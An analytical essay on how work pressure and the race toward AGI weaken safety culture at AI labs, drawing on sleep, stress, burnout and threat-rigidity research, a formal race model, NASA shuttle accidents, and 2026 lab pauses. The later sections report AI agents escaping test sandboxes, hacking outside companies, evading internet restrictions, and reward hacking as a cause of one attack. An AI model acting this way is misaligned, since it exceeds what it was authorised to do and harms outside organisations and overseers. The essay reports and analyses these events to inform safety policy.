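People can work long hours and still get enough sleep, up to a point. An 80-hour week spread over seven days leaves more than 12 hours a day, which is enough for a full night's sleep and other activities. A 100-hour week leaves less than ten hours a day. Meals, commuting and family could easily take four of those, leaving less than six for sleep.

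People also differ in how much sleep they can lose without harm, and the differences seem to be stable. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) cites an experiment in which people went without sleep on two occasions. The drop in their sense of energy the first time predicted the drop the second time almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). A manager who copes well with short nights may wrongly assume that her team does too.

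The results apply best to the more monotonous parts of an evaluator's job. Reading the 150th nearly identical transcript for a small sign of trouble is a lot like watching a screen for a signal. Deciding whether a model is ready is less like that, because people can take their time, look things up and correct each other. Staff at AI labs can also drink coffee, which strict sleep experiments don't allow. Some earlier experiments that found little harm from short sleep let participants leave the sleep laboratory, so nobody could be sure the participants had slept only as much as permitted or avoided caffeine.

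### Hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson tested whether people in a hurry ignore someone who may need help. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. An assistant told some that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

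Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late. With 40 students in total, these percentages work out to 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10, so one more helper would have doubled the rate among the late students. The experiment is reasonable evidence that hurry reduced helping, but the groups were too small to give a reliable estimate of how much.

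The experiment became famous partly because some of the students were on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan, the parable about helping an injured stranger. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those who were going to talk about careers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people a real effect could easily have gone undetected, so the result only weakly supports the popular claim that thinking about ethics makes no difference.

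Afterwards, almost all the hurried students remembered the man as someone who might have needed help. Some said they hadn't seen the situation as an ethical decision. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, and Darley and Batson thought these students had felt torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter waiting for them.

An evaluator who is late for a launch meeting might scroll past a disabled log without recognising it as a safety problem. Or she might recognise the problem, and her judgement of the risk may be sound, but she says nothing because 50 colleagues are waiting for her results.

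Among the 16 students who helped, hurry had no significant effect on the kind of help they gave. Darley and Batson suggested that people decide instantly whether to help but think harder about how. If the same is true at labs, hurry would do the most harm when someone first sees an odd result, and less once an investigation has begun. But each student passed the man only once, whereas a release takes weeks and colleagues may look at the same result later.

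### Strain that lasts years

Most evidence about burnout and mistakes comes from hospitals. *Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety* (2019) reviewed 21 studies and estimated a 66.4% chance that a clinician with burnout would do worse on patient safety than one without it. The equivalent chance for short-term stress was at most 58%, so the link with burnout looks considerably stronger. However, the stress results come from experiments in which researchers chose who was stressed. The burnout studies only observed clinicians, so understaffing, for example, could have caused both the burnout and the accidents.

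*Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts* cites a large meta-analysis in which burned-out doctors had about twice the odds of being involved in a patient-safety incident (odds ratio 2.04). If 10% of other doctors were involved in an incident in a given period, about 18% of burned-out doctors would be.

Many of these studies rely on doctors' reports of their own mistakes. Burned-out doctors may make more errors, or they may blame themselves more. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* (2025) found that, in two reviews, burnout was related to the errors that staff reported but not to those that auditors found in patients' charts.

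Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2008) looked for medication errors in the records of 123 junior doctors at three American children's hospitals. Doctors with depression made about six times as many errors as those without it, but doctors with burnout made no more than those without burnout. If lab staff are similar, a survey that asks only about burnout could miss the people making the most errors.

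Mistakes can also cause burnout, because a doctor who has harmed a patient may become exhausted and withdrawn. Studies that follow people over time help show which came first. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes one by Hayashino and colleagues, who surveyed 836 doctors in Japan twice. Those who were emotionally exhausted in the first survey later reported errors at 2.3 times the rate of the others. This makes it less likely that the errors came first, but a badly run hospital could still have caused both the exhaustion and the errors, and the doctors were again reporting their own mistakes.

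The comparison with medicine is limited. A nurse gives many doses a day, and a wrong one may harm a patient within hours, whereas an evaluator may make only a few important decisions a year, and the effects of a mistake may take months to appear. For the evaluator, the detachment that comes with burnout could matter more than slips of attention. She might record the three odd runs accurately but not care enough to find out why they happened, and an audit of her records would find no error.

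### Groups under threat

Releasing a model is usually a group decision. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposes that individuals, groups and organisations all become more rigid when something threatens their vital interests. It argues that they consider less information, control moves to fewer and more senior people, and everyone falls back on familiar responses. The paper bases this thesis on existing studies and does not test it with new data.

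A lab that feared a rival's launch could go through the same steps. It might invite fewer people to review a model, leave the release date to two executives, and reuse its previous tests. Those tests could miss a new kind of danger. Routine works better against a familiar problem. A security team that has dealt with ten stolen passwords should probably handle the eleventh the same way. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* similarly concludes that learned responses are sometimes effective but often fail against a large threat that nobody foresaw.

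Later studies support parts of the thesis. Amabile and Conti (1999) studied a large high-technology company before, during and after major job cuts. Employees reported less support for creative work during the cuts and a modest recovery afterwards. This fits the idea that threatened organisations fall back on familiar methods. But job cuts also break up teams, which could reduce creativity even if nobody felt threatened.

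The prediction about control has weaker support. In a 1985 management simulation by Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly, groups under threat used less information but did not centralise their decisions. In 1991 James Driskell and Eduardo Salas reported that stress made group leaders more willing to accept information from others, almost the opposite of what the thesis predicts. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed the research since 1981 in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) and found that it had often strayed from the theory's core arguments. They called for clearer evidence about which threats make organisations rigid, and under what conditions.

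Competition for AGI may not count as a threat in this sense. Frontier labs are growing quickly, and *Managerial autism* (Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) notes that the stress inside fast-growing Australian companies was often positive and had little to do with outside events. Under the same deadline, an executive who sees AGI mainly as an opportunity might stay open to new information, while one who thinks a rival is about to win everything might become rigid.

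### When pressure helps

Many people believe that performance follows an upside-down U, improving with pressure up to a point and then declining. The idea goes back to an experiment on punishment and learning in mice, published in 1908, which is a weak basis for a general law about stress at work. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson taught the mice to choose the lighter of two boxes by giving them electric shocks when they chose wrongly. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but moderate shocks worked best when the choice was harder.

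*Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* notes that later research has found a more complicated relationship between stress and choice. The curve is also hard to disprove. If people do better under more pressure, a believer can conclude that they had too little before, and if they do worse, that they now have too much. Shields and colleagues found that more severe stress harmed working memory more, but this is consistent with both a steady decline and an upside-down U. A manager therefore can't use the curve to work out whether her team needs more pressure or less.

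There is better evidence that short-term stress can improve some decisions. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence* (Shields, Lam and colleagues, 2016), 61 students took the speech and arithmetic test while 58 others did calmer tasks. Both groups then answered questions that measured, among other things, whether the wording of a choice changed their answer and whether they knew the limits of their own knowledge. The stressed group did better. The researchers had thought stress might help because a bad mood can make people think more analytically.

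These skills matter more to an evaluator than choosing between lotteries does. She needs to notice when the same result sounds more reassuring as "197 clean runs" than as "three failures", and to admit when she can't explain a result. But the researchers excluded anyone with recent serious sleep problems, so the benefit may not extend to someone who is both worried and exhausted, as people could well be in the last week before a release.

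*Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reported that military cadets did better on a test of attention and mental control after a parachute jump than before it. The jump may have sharpened their attention, though people also tend to improve when they repeat such a test.

Experience can also protect people's judgement under time pressure. Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall (1988) compared chess games played at normal speed with games in which each player had five minutes. The faster pace worsened weaker players' moves more than masters' moves. Masters recognise many positions immediately because they have seen thousands like them and learned which moves lose. An experienced evaluator may recognise common software faults just as quickly, but her experience will help less with a behaviour that no earlier model has shown.

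### Experiments with programmers

One experiment on software work comes closer to what lab staff do. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Davide Fucci, Giuseppe Scanniello and colleagues gave a programming task to 45 students, 23 of whom had stayed awake the night before. The sleepless students' programs were about 50% lower in quality. Those students had agreed to stay awake, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Missing a whole night's sleep is also more extreme than the short nights most busy people have.

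Mika Mäntylä and colleagues (2014) studied time pressure among 54 people who wrote test cases and checked software requirements for problems. People worked more efficiently under pressure, and there was no clear evidence that they worked less well. The researchers concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods could be useful on well-structured, straightforward tasks.

Running a standard set of tests on a model fits that description, but deciding whether three odd runs are a warning sign does not. Researchers can count mistakes in an experiment because they know the right answers, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a new model might do. If the evaluator wrongly dismisses the disabled log, she may never find out, and so may never learn from the mistake as a chess player learns from a lost game.

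## Why leaders race on, and when they pause

Several executives who warn that AI could end in catastrophe also run the companies building it fastest. They usually explain this by saying that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. A person can sincerely believe this, but the argument rests on several claims, some much weaker than others.

### The argument for staying in front

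Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic set out to build AI carefully and so push the rest of the industry to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

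Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI concluded around 2017 that AI improves mainly through more computing power. He says the company sought far more of it than planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI.

The argument has five premises:

1. Other companies will build AGI soon even if this lab stops.
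2. A lab in the lead has much more influence over safety than a lab further back.
3. This lab is more careful than the one that would replace it.
4. By competing, it does not speed up the others so much that the harm outweighs its good influence.
5. It will give up some of its lead for safety when the danger becomes acute.

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, others would almost certainly carry on. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, Amodei thinks leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models trail by six to twelve months. It is less certain that others would carry on if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, and AGI might then come considerably later. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that these two dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up.

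The advantage of being first is also smaller than it sounds. Amodei admits in a footnote that a lab can set an example from behind, though less powerfully, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* cites this in arguing against him. Alignment research is a better reason to stay close to the frontier, because it needs strong models, but a lab doesn't need to have them first. Pachocki notes that advances in alignment have mostly grown out of general progress. For example, researchers could only start reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour once models reasoned in writing.

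Each chief executive must also believe that his own company is the careful one. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that each trusts himself to develop AGI safely and distrusts the others. At most one company can be the most careful, and even that one may not be careful enough. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

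Competing also speeds up everyone else. Amodei concedes this, and thezvi objects that Anthropic draws other labs into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. This effect could cancel the benefit of having a careful lab compete. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if the careful lab builds it first and 20% if a rival does, and that the careful lab has an even chance of winning if it competes. Competing then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if the competition makes both labs rush and raises each risk by a third, the overall risk is back at 20%.

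Only a lab's behaviour can show whether it would give up part of its lead, and labs' decisions in 2026 are the best evidence so far.

### What a short timeline changes

If AGI were 20 years away, a worried lab could stop, campaign for a treaty and give regulators time to learn. If it is two years away, today's leading companies will probably still be ahead when it arrives, and a lab that drops out won't have time to return. Governments may also be too slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards alongside legislation because laws take time. Pachocki says defenders have only a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models, and he considers the need to do so the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

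The same forecast can support a pause. A six-month delay adds 25% to the time left for safety research if AGI is two years away, but only 2.5% if it is 20 years away. Researchers can also make better use of the time when AGI is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so there was little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

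People who agree about the danger can therefore act in opposite ways. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's September assessment of the danger matched Jacob Coxon's almost point by point. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week, while Amodei continued to run it. They disagree about what one company can achieve by holding back, a question that predicting when AGI will arrive doesn't settle.

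### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

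A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which adds 0.008 to its expected payoff because its AI avoids disaster about 80% of the time. But disaster also becomes 0.01 more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and this remains true until both teams reach 0.5, where the two effects are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a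 set of choices in which no team benefits from changing its own choice alone.

At that point half of all races end in disaster, and each team gets a working AI only 25% of the time. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had a 50% chance of getting one. Yet if one team chooses complete safety, the other can raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54 by choosing a safety level of 0.9. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs as facing the same kind of dilemma.

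Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. In the table, *x* is a team's capability and *∆* is the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety levels cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
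| Everyone's | *∆*/*e* for the top team | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

With numbers put in, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
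| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill both make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. But extra teams help when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes big risks is then less likely to win.

Surprisingly, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Frontier labs are closest to this case, since they compare benchmark scores and hire each other's staff. But secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals who agree to slow down need to check on each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in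 the way of trust.

In the model, every team understands the danger equally well and cuts corners only because the others might. If one of the two teams quits, the other has nobody to beat and chooses complete safety, so the risk falls from 50% to zero. Taken literally, the model implies that a worried lab should leave the race.

This changes if the rival is careless and always chooses a safety level of 0. The next two results are not in the original paper but use its assumptions, with *µ* and *e* both at 1 and capabilities unknown. If the careful team quits, disaster is certain. If it stays, its best choice is to lower its own safety level to one third, which lets it win 22% of the time and build a working AI about 7% of the time. Staying therefore lowers the risk of disaster from 100% to 93%.

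Now suppose that the rival does understand the danger and is convinced that the careful team will keep complete safety whatever happens. The rival's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82, and the risk is 12%. The careful team gets a working AI in a third of cases, compared with a quarter in the ordinary race. A promise to be safe can therefore help both the lab that makes it and everyone else, if rivals believe it.

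The model also leaves out time, governments and any small accidents that could teach the teams something before the race ends. It treats safety and capability as separate, whereas Pachocki describes them as intertwined. It also assumes a single race for a prize so large that coming second is worth little. People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI tend to believe this about the real race, so a short timeline could make them behave like the teams in the model. People who expect decades of gradual competition have less reason to behave that way.

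### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule the leading team follows when every team's capability is public.

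Competition explains this decision best, since a new incident or a stricter law would have been a reason to strengthen the pledge. Fear of AGI may have contributed, because a lab that fears a rival will build AGI first has more reason to avoid restricting itself. Anthropic also gave up whatever influence a firm promise had on competitors, though they may never have believed that it would keep the promise.

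Yet Anthropic was also holding back a model at the time. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had withheld Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In April, Anthropic disclosed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Outsiders could check this specific danger, and the company accepted the delay because of it. Withholding a model from customers is less drastic than stopping training, however, because a lab can still use the model for its own research.

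In June, Anthropic proposed a conditional pause. According to Verdict, the company wanted it to be possible to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work so that society and alignment research could catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause would depend on several well-resourced labs in several countries stopping on the same terms. The company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

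OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both positions let a company support a slowdown in principle while continuing its own work.

### Why training stopped between July and September

The pauses that summer came soon after security breaches by the labs' own AI systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, OpenAI specified that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic,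 whose models had breached three organisations during tests, announced on August 31 that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

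Fear of AGI alone can't explain the timing, because these executives had expected AGI for years and kept building it. Pachocki recalls that he and a colleague spent a night at the office in mid-2023 trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert other people. OpenAI continued to scale up its models for three years after that.

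Expectations probably affected how seriously leaders took the incidents. Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage, but it alarmed him because he expected much stronger models soon. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Someone who expected slow progress could have treated the same attack as an ordinary security failure.

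Commercial interest is harder to rule out. OpenAI's summer pause didn't prevent the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Shelving Astra's successor probably cost more, but a model that attacks outsiders could also bring lawsuits and drive customers away, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. US regulation is a weaker explanation, because in November Amodei was still asking for a law that would let regulators block dangerous training.

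### Employees and executives ask for a slower race

While these incidents were unfolding, employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no lab could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported.

The public list had 1,134 signatories by July 28, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed, as did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned.

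Employees took little risk by signing, since their bosses had signed too, and some may have felt pressure to add their names. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, which suggests that many didn't feel entirely safe. Most of Anthropic's staff probably didn't sign. Even on the previous December's headcount of about 3,000, only 18% did. Some of the others may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

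Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Executives could support a letter asking governments to restrain all companies because they want to slow down but fear being the only ones to do so, or because they don't intend to slow down and expect governments to refuse. Some signatories went further than their employers. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared a coming explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

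Pachocki made a similar case on September 6. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had common safety standards. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He said he didn't think the research community as a whole should do this.

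Six days later Amodei published his own call to slow down. He gave two reasons, the faster progress he had seen since roughly the start of summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

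Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Infobae noted lets outsiders verify what Anthropic does without slowing the company down. Talks about limiting progress might break US competition law, so Amodei wanted the government to exempt them. He also suggested an international "speed limit" on self-improving AI, comparable to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

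Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India noted in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

### What followed from October

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. According to thezvi, however, the labs haven't granted all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. On October 9, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch agents reaching outside systems.

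Anthropic's clearest slowdown was its decision to move the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, which Amodei announced on November 30. The company was also reassigning more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, Mathur reported. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If so, concern about future models is a better explanation here than it was in the summer, and six weeks is a significant amount of time to give up when rivals are only months behind.

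Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If a lab finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research about 15% of the time. A 60-day wait would keep it out about two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait almost all the time. Anthropic's rule therefore slows self-improvement only slightly, while the proposed law could slow it considerably. Anthropic seems to have chosen about the longest wait it could adopt on its own without risking its position.

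Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. No outsider saw the original November schedule, and none can check when training starts. Anthropic went public on November 19, and its October filing for the share sale had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. After the sale, the company announced the same delay as a safety measure.

Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But Anthropic had released new models ten days before the listing, so the delay didn't affect anything it was selling that quarter. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

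### Opponents of a slowdown

The US and Chinese governments both objected to slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. His view corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the race model. President Trump also rejected Amodei's proposal, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto.

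Anthropic has argued for keeping America's lead in AI, warning that authoritarian governments could otherwise shape the rules for AI and automate repression. In November Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, citing the danger of authoritarian states taking the lead, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this was possible.

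According to thezvi, the United States has a larger lead than Amodei assumes and other ways to restrain China. He also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how it would notice if it couldn't. The second objection seems more serious, because a promise to stop means little unless the company says what evidence would make it stop.

Financial risk also makes a slowdown harder. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI. A government that forced a slowdown might cause a market crash and lose ground to China, and it would get no visible credit for preventing a catastrophe.

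### Are the warnings self-serving?

Some critics don't believe the executives. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to go full speed ahead. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion, and warnings about a product's power also advertise that product. Rules written with today's leaders in mind could also make it harder for smaller companies to catch up.

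Advertising can't explain everything, though. Coxon gained nothing commercially by quitting, and neither did the 267 people who signed the letter anonymously. Herbst reports that Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, said that when he joined, the company didn't allow anyone at any level to talk publicly about human extinction. A company that saw such talk as good publicity would have had no reason to forbid it. Maini was speaking to Palisade Research, an advocacy group that shares his concerns, so his account calls for some caution, but it counts against the simplest form of the accusation.

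Companies' actions on binding rules are better evidence of their motives than their leaders' writing. In September, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat laws requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Days later, Altman promised to let independent evaluators into the company voluntarily. OpenAI could withdraw that invitation if the findings became inconvenient, but it would still have to obey an audit law.

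## How pressure reaches safety culture

Pressure can weaken safety at a lab even if no executive decides to accept more risk. A team with a deadline tests for fewer days, a worried engineer keeps quiet because everyone is busy, or an experienced evaluator leaves and a newcomer takes over her work. Each change is small and has an ordinary explanation. After a year of such changes, staff may accept test results that would once have alarmed them.

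### How work drifts towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of drift in 1997. He pictured work as bounded by three limits: the organisation goes bankrupt if costs rise too far, people can't keep up if the workload rises too far, and there is an accident if precautions fall too far. Managers ask for more output at lower cost and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which both move the work towards an accident. People feel cost and workload every day, but they usually can't see how close an accident is until it happens.

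Suppose an evaluator normally spends two days reading 200 transcripts of a model's behaviour. In a busy week she reads 50 and finds nothing wrong. Her manager gets the results early, the release goes well, and 50 becomes the usual number, though both of them acted sensibly on what they knew.

Rasmussen thought backup protections could hide the drift. If a lab has several safeguards, a weakness in one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. The evaluator may skim because she trusts the automatic monitoring. The monitoring team may skip internal tests because it trusts the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.

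In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people stop noticing warning signs. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite years of damage to the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets. Engineers first saw the damage as a departure from the design, but they analysed it and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight came back safely, so when slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers were mostly following NASA's procedures, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

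The shift in the baseline people use for comparison matters more than any single decision. If each warning sign a team accepts is 10% worse than the last, the signs it accepts will be nearly twice as bad after seven rounds and almost ten times as bad after 24, without anyone having to approve a tenfold increase.

Neither theory requires anyone to expect AGI. Expecting it soon would add to the demand for output, but it could also make people think harder about accidents, so the overall effect isn't obvious.

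### Columbia and the countdown

On January 16, 2003, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

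Much of the schedule pressure came from the International Space Station, which had gone billions of dollars over budget. The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. To show that it could keep a promise, NASA committed to a launch date of February 19, 2004, for the connecting module that would complete the station's core. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. Meeting it meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months, and by the end of 2002 almost no slack remained. Plans for making up lost days included working weekends and holidays and adding a third daily shift.

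Foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures. The original design didn't allow for debris hitting the shuttle. But the shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, a large piece broke off the same part of the tank that would later shed foam on Columbia's flight, and hit a booster. NASA had formally classed earlier losses from that spot as anomalies. This time managers only asked for an analysis, then let its due date slip to February 2003 and launched two more shuttles in the meantime, the second of which was Columbia.

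While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers never followed up. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer tool calibrated on much smaller debris. The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe, and without pictures they couldn't prove either. The mission's managers were supposed to meet every day but met five times in 16 days, and not at all over a holiday weekend. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave danger and reminding colleagues of NASA's posters urging people to speak up about safety. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

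The board wrote that managers had worried about the foam mainly as a threat to the schedule. It was less certain that the schedule had caused their decisions, concluding only that the launch date "may well have subtly influenced" how they handled the two foam strikes. The board was this cautious even after holding more than 200 formal interviews and reading tens of thousands of documents, which is a good reason to hesitate before blaming haste for an accident at an AI lab on the basis of a few news reports.

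### How far the comparison goes

A release date affects a lab much as the countdown affected NASA, because everyone can see what a delay would lose them but nobody can measure the harm it would prevent. Labs have also grown used to some anomalies, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier models. When developers find a case, they fix it and carry on. The only damage is usually a misleading score, but in July 2026 reward hacking was a primary cause of the attack on Hugging Face.

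But NASA had no competitor about to launch first, so the labs may be under greater pressure. Past successes are also weaker evidence of safety for the labs. NASA flew the same few shuttles for two decades, whereas a lab replaces its best model every few months, so a clean record with the old model may mean little for the new one.

The space shuttle Columbia could not return to the launch pad after the foam hit, but a lab can switch off a test, investigate and restart it the next day. If staff don't stop a dangerous test, either they didn't recognise the danger or they thought even a day's delay was too long. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires interviewing the people involved.

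### Less time for testing

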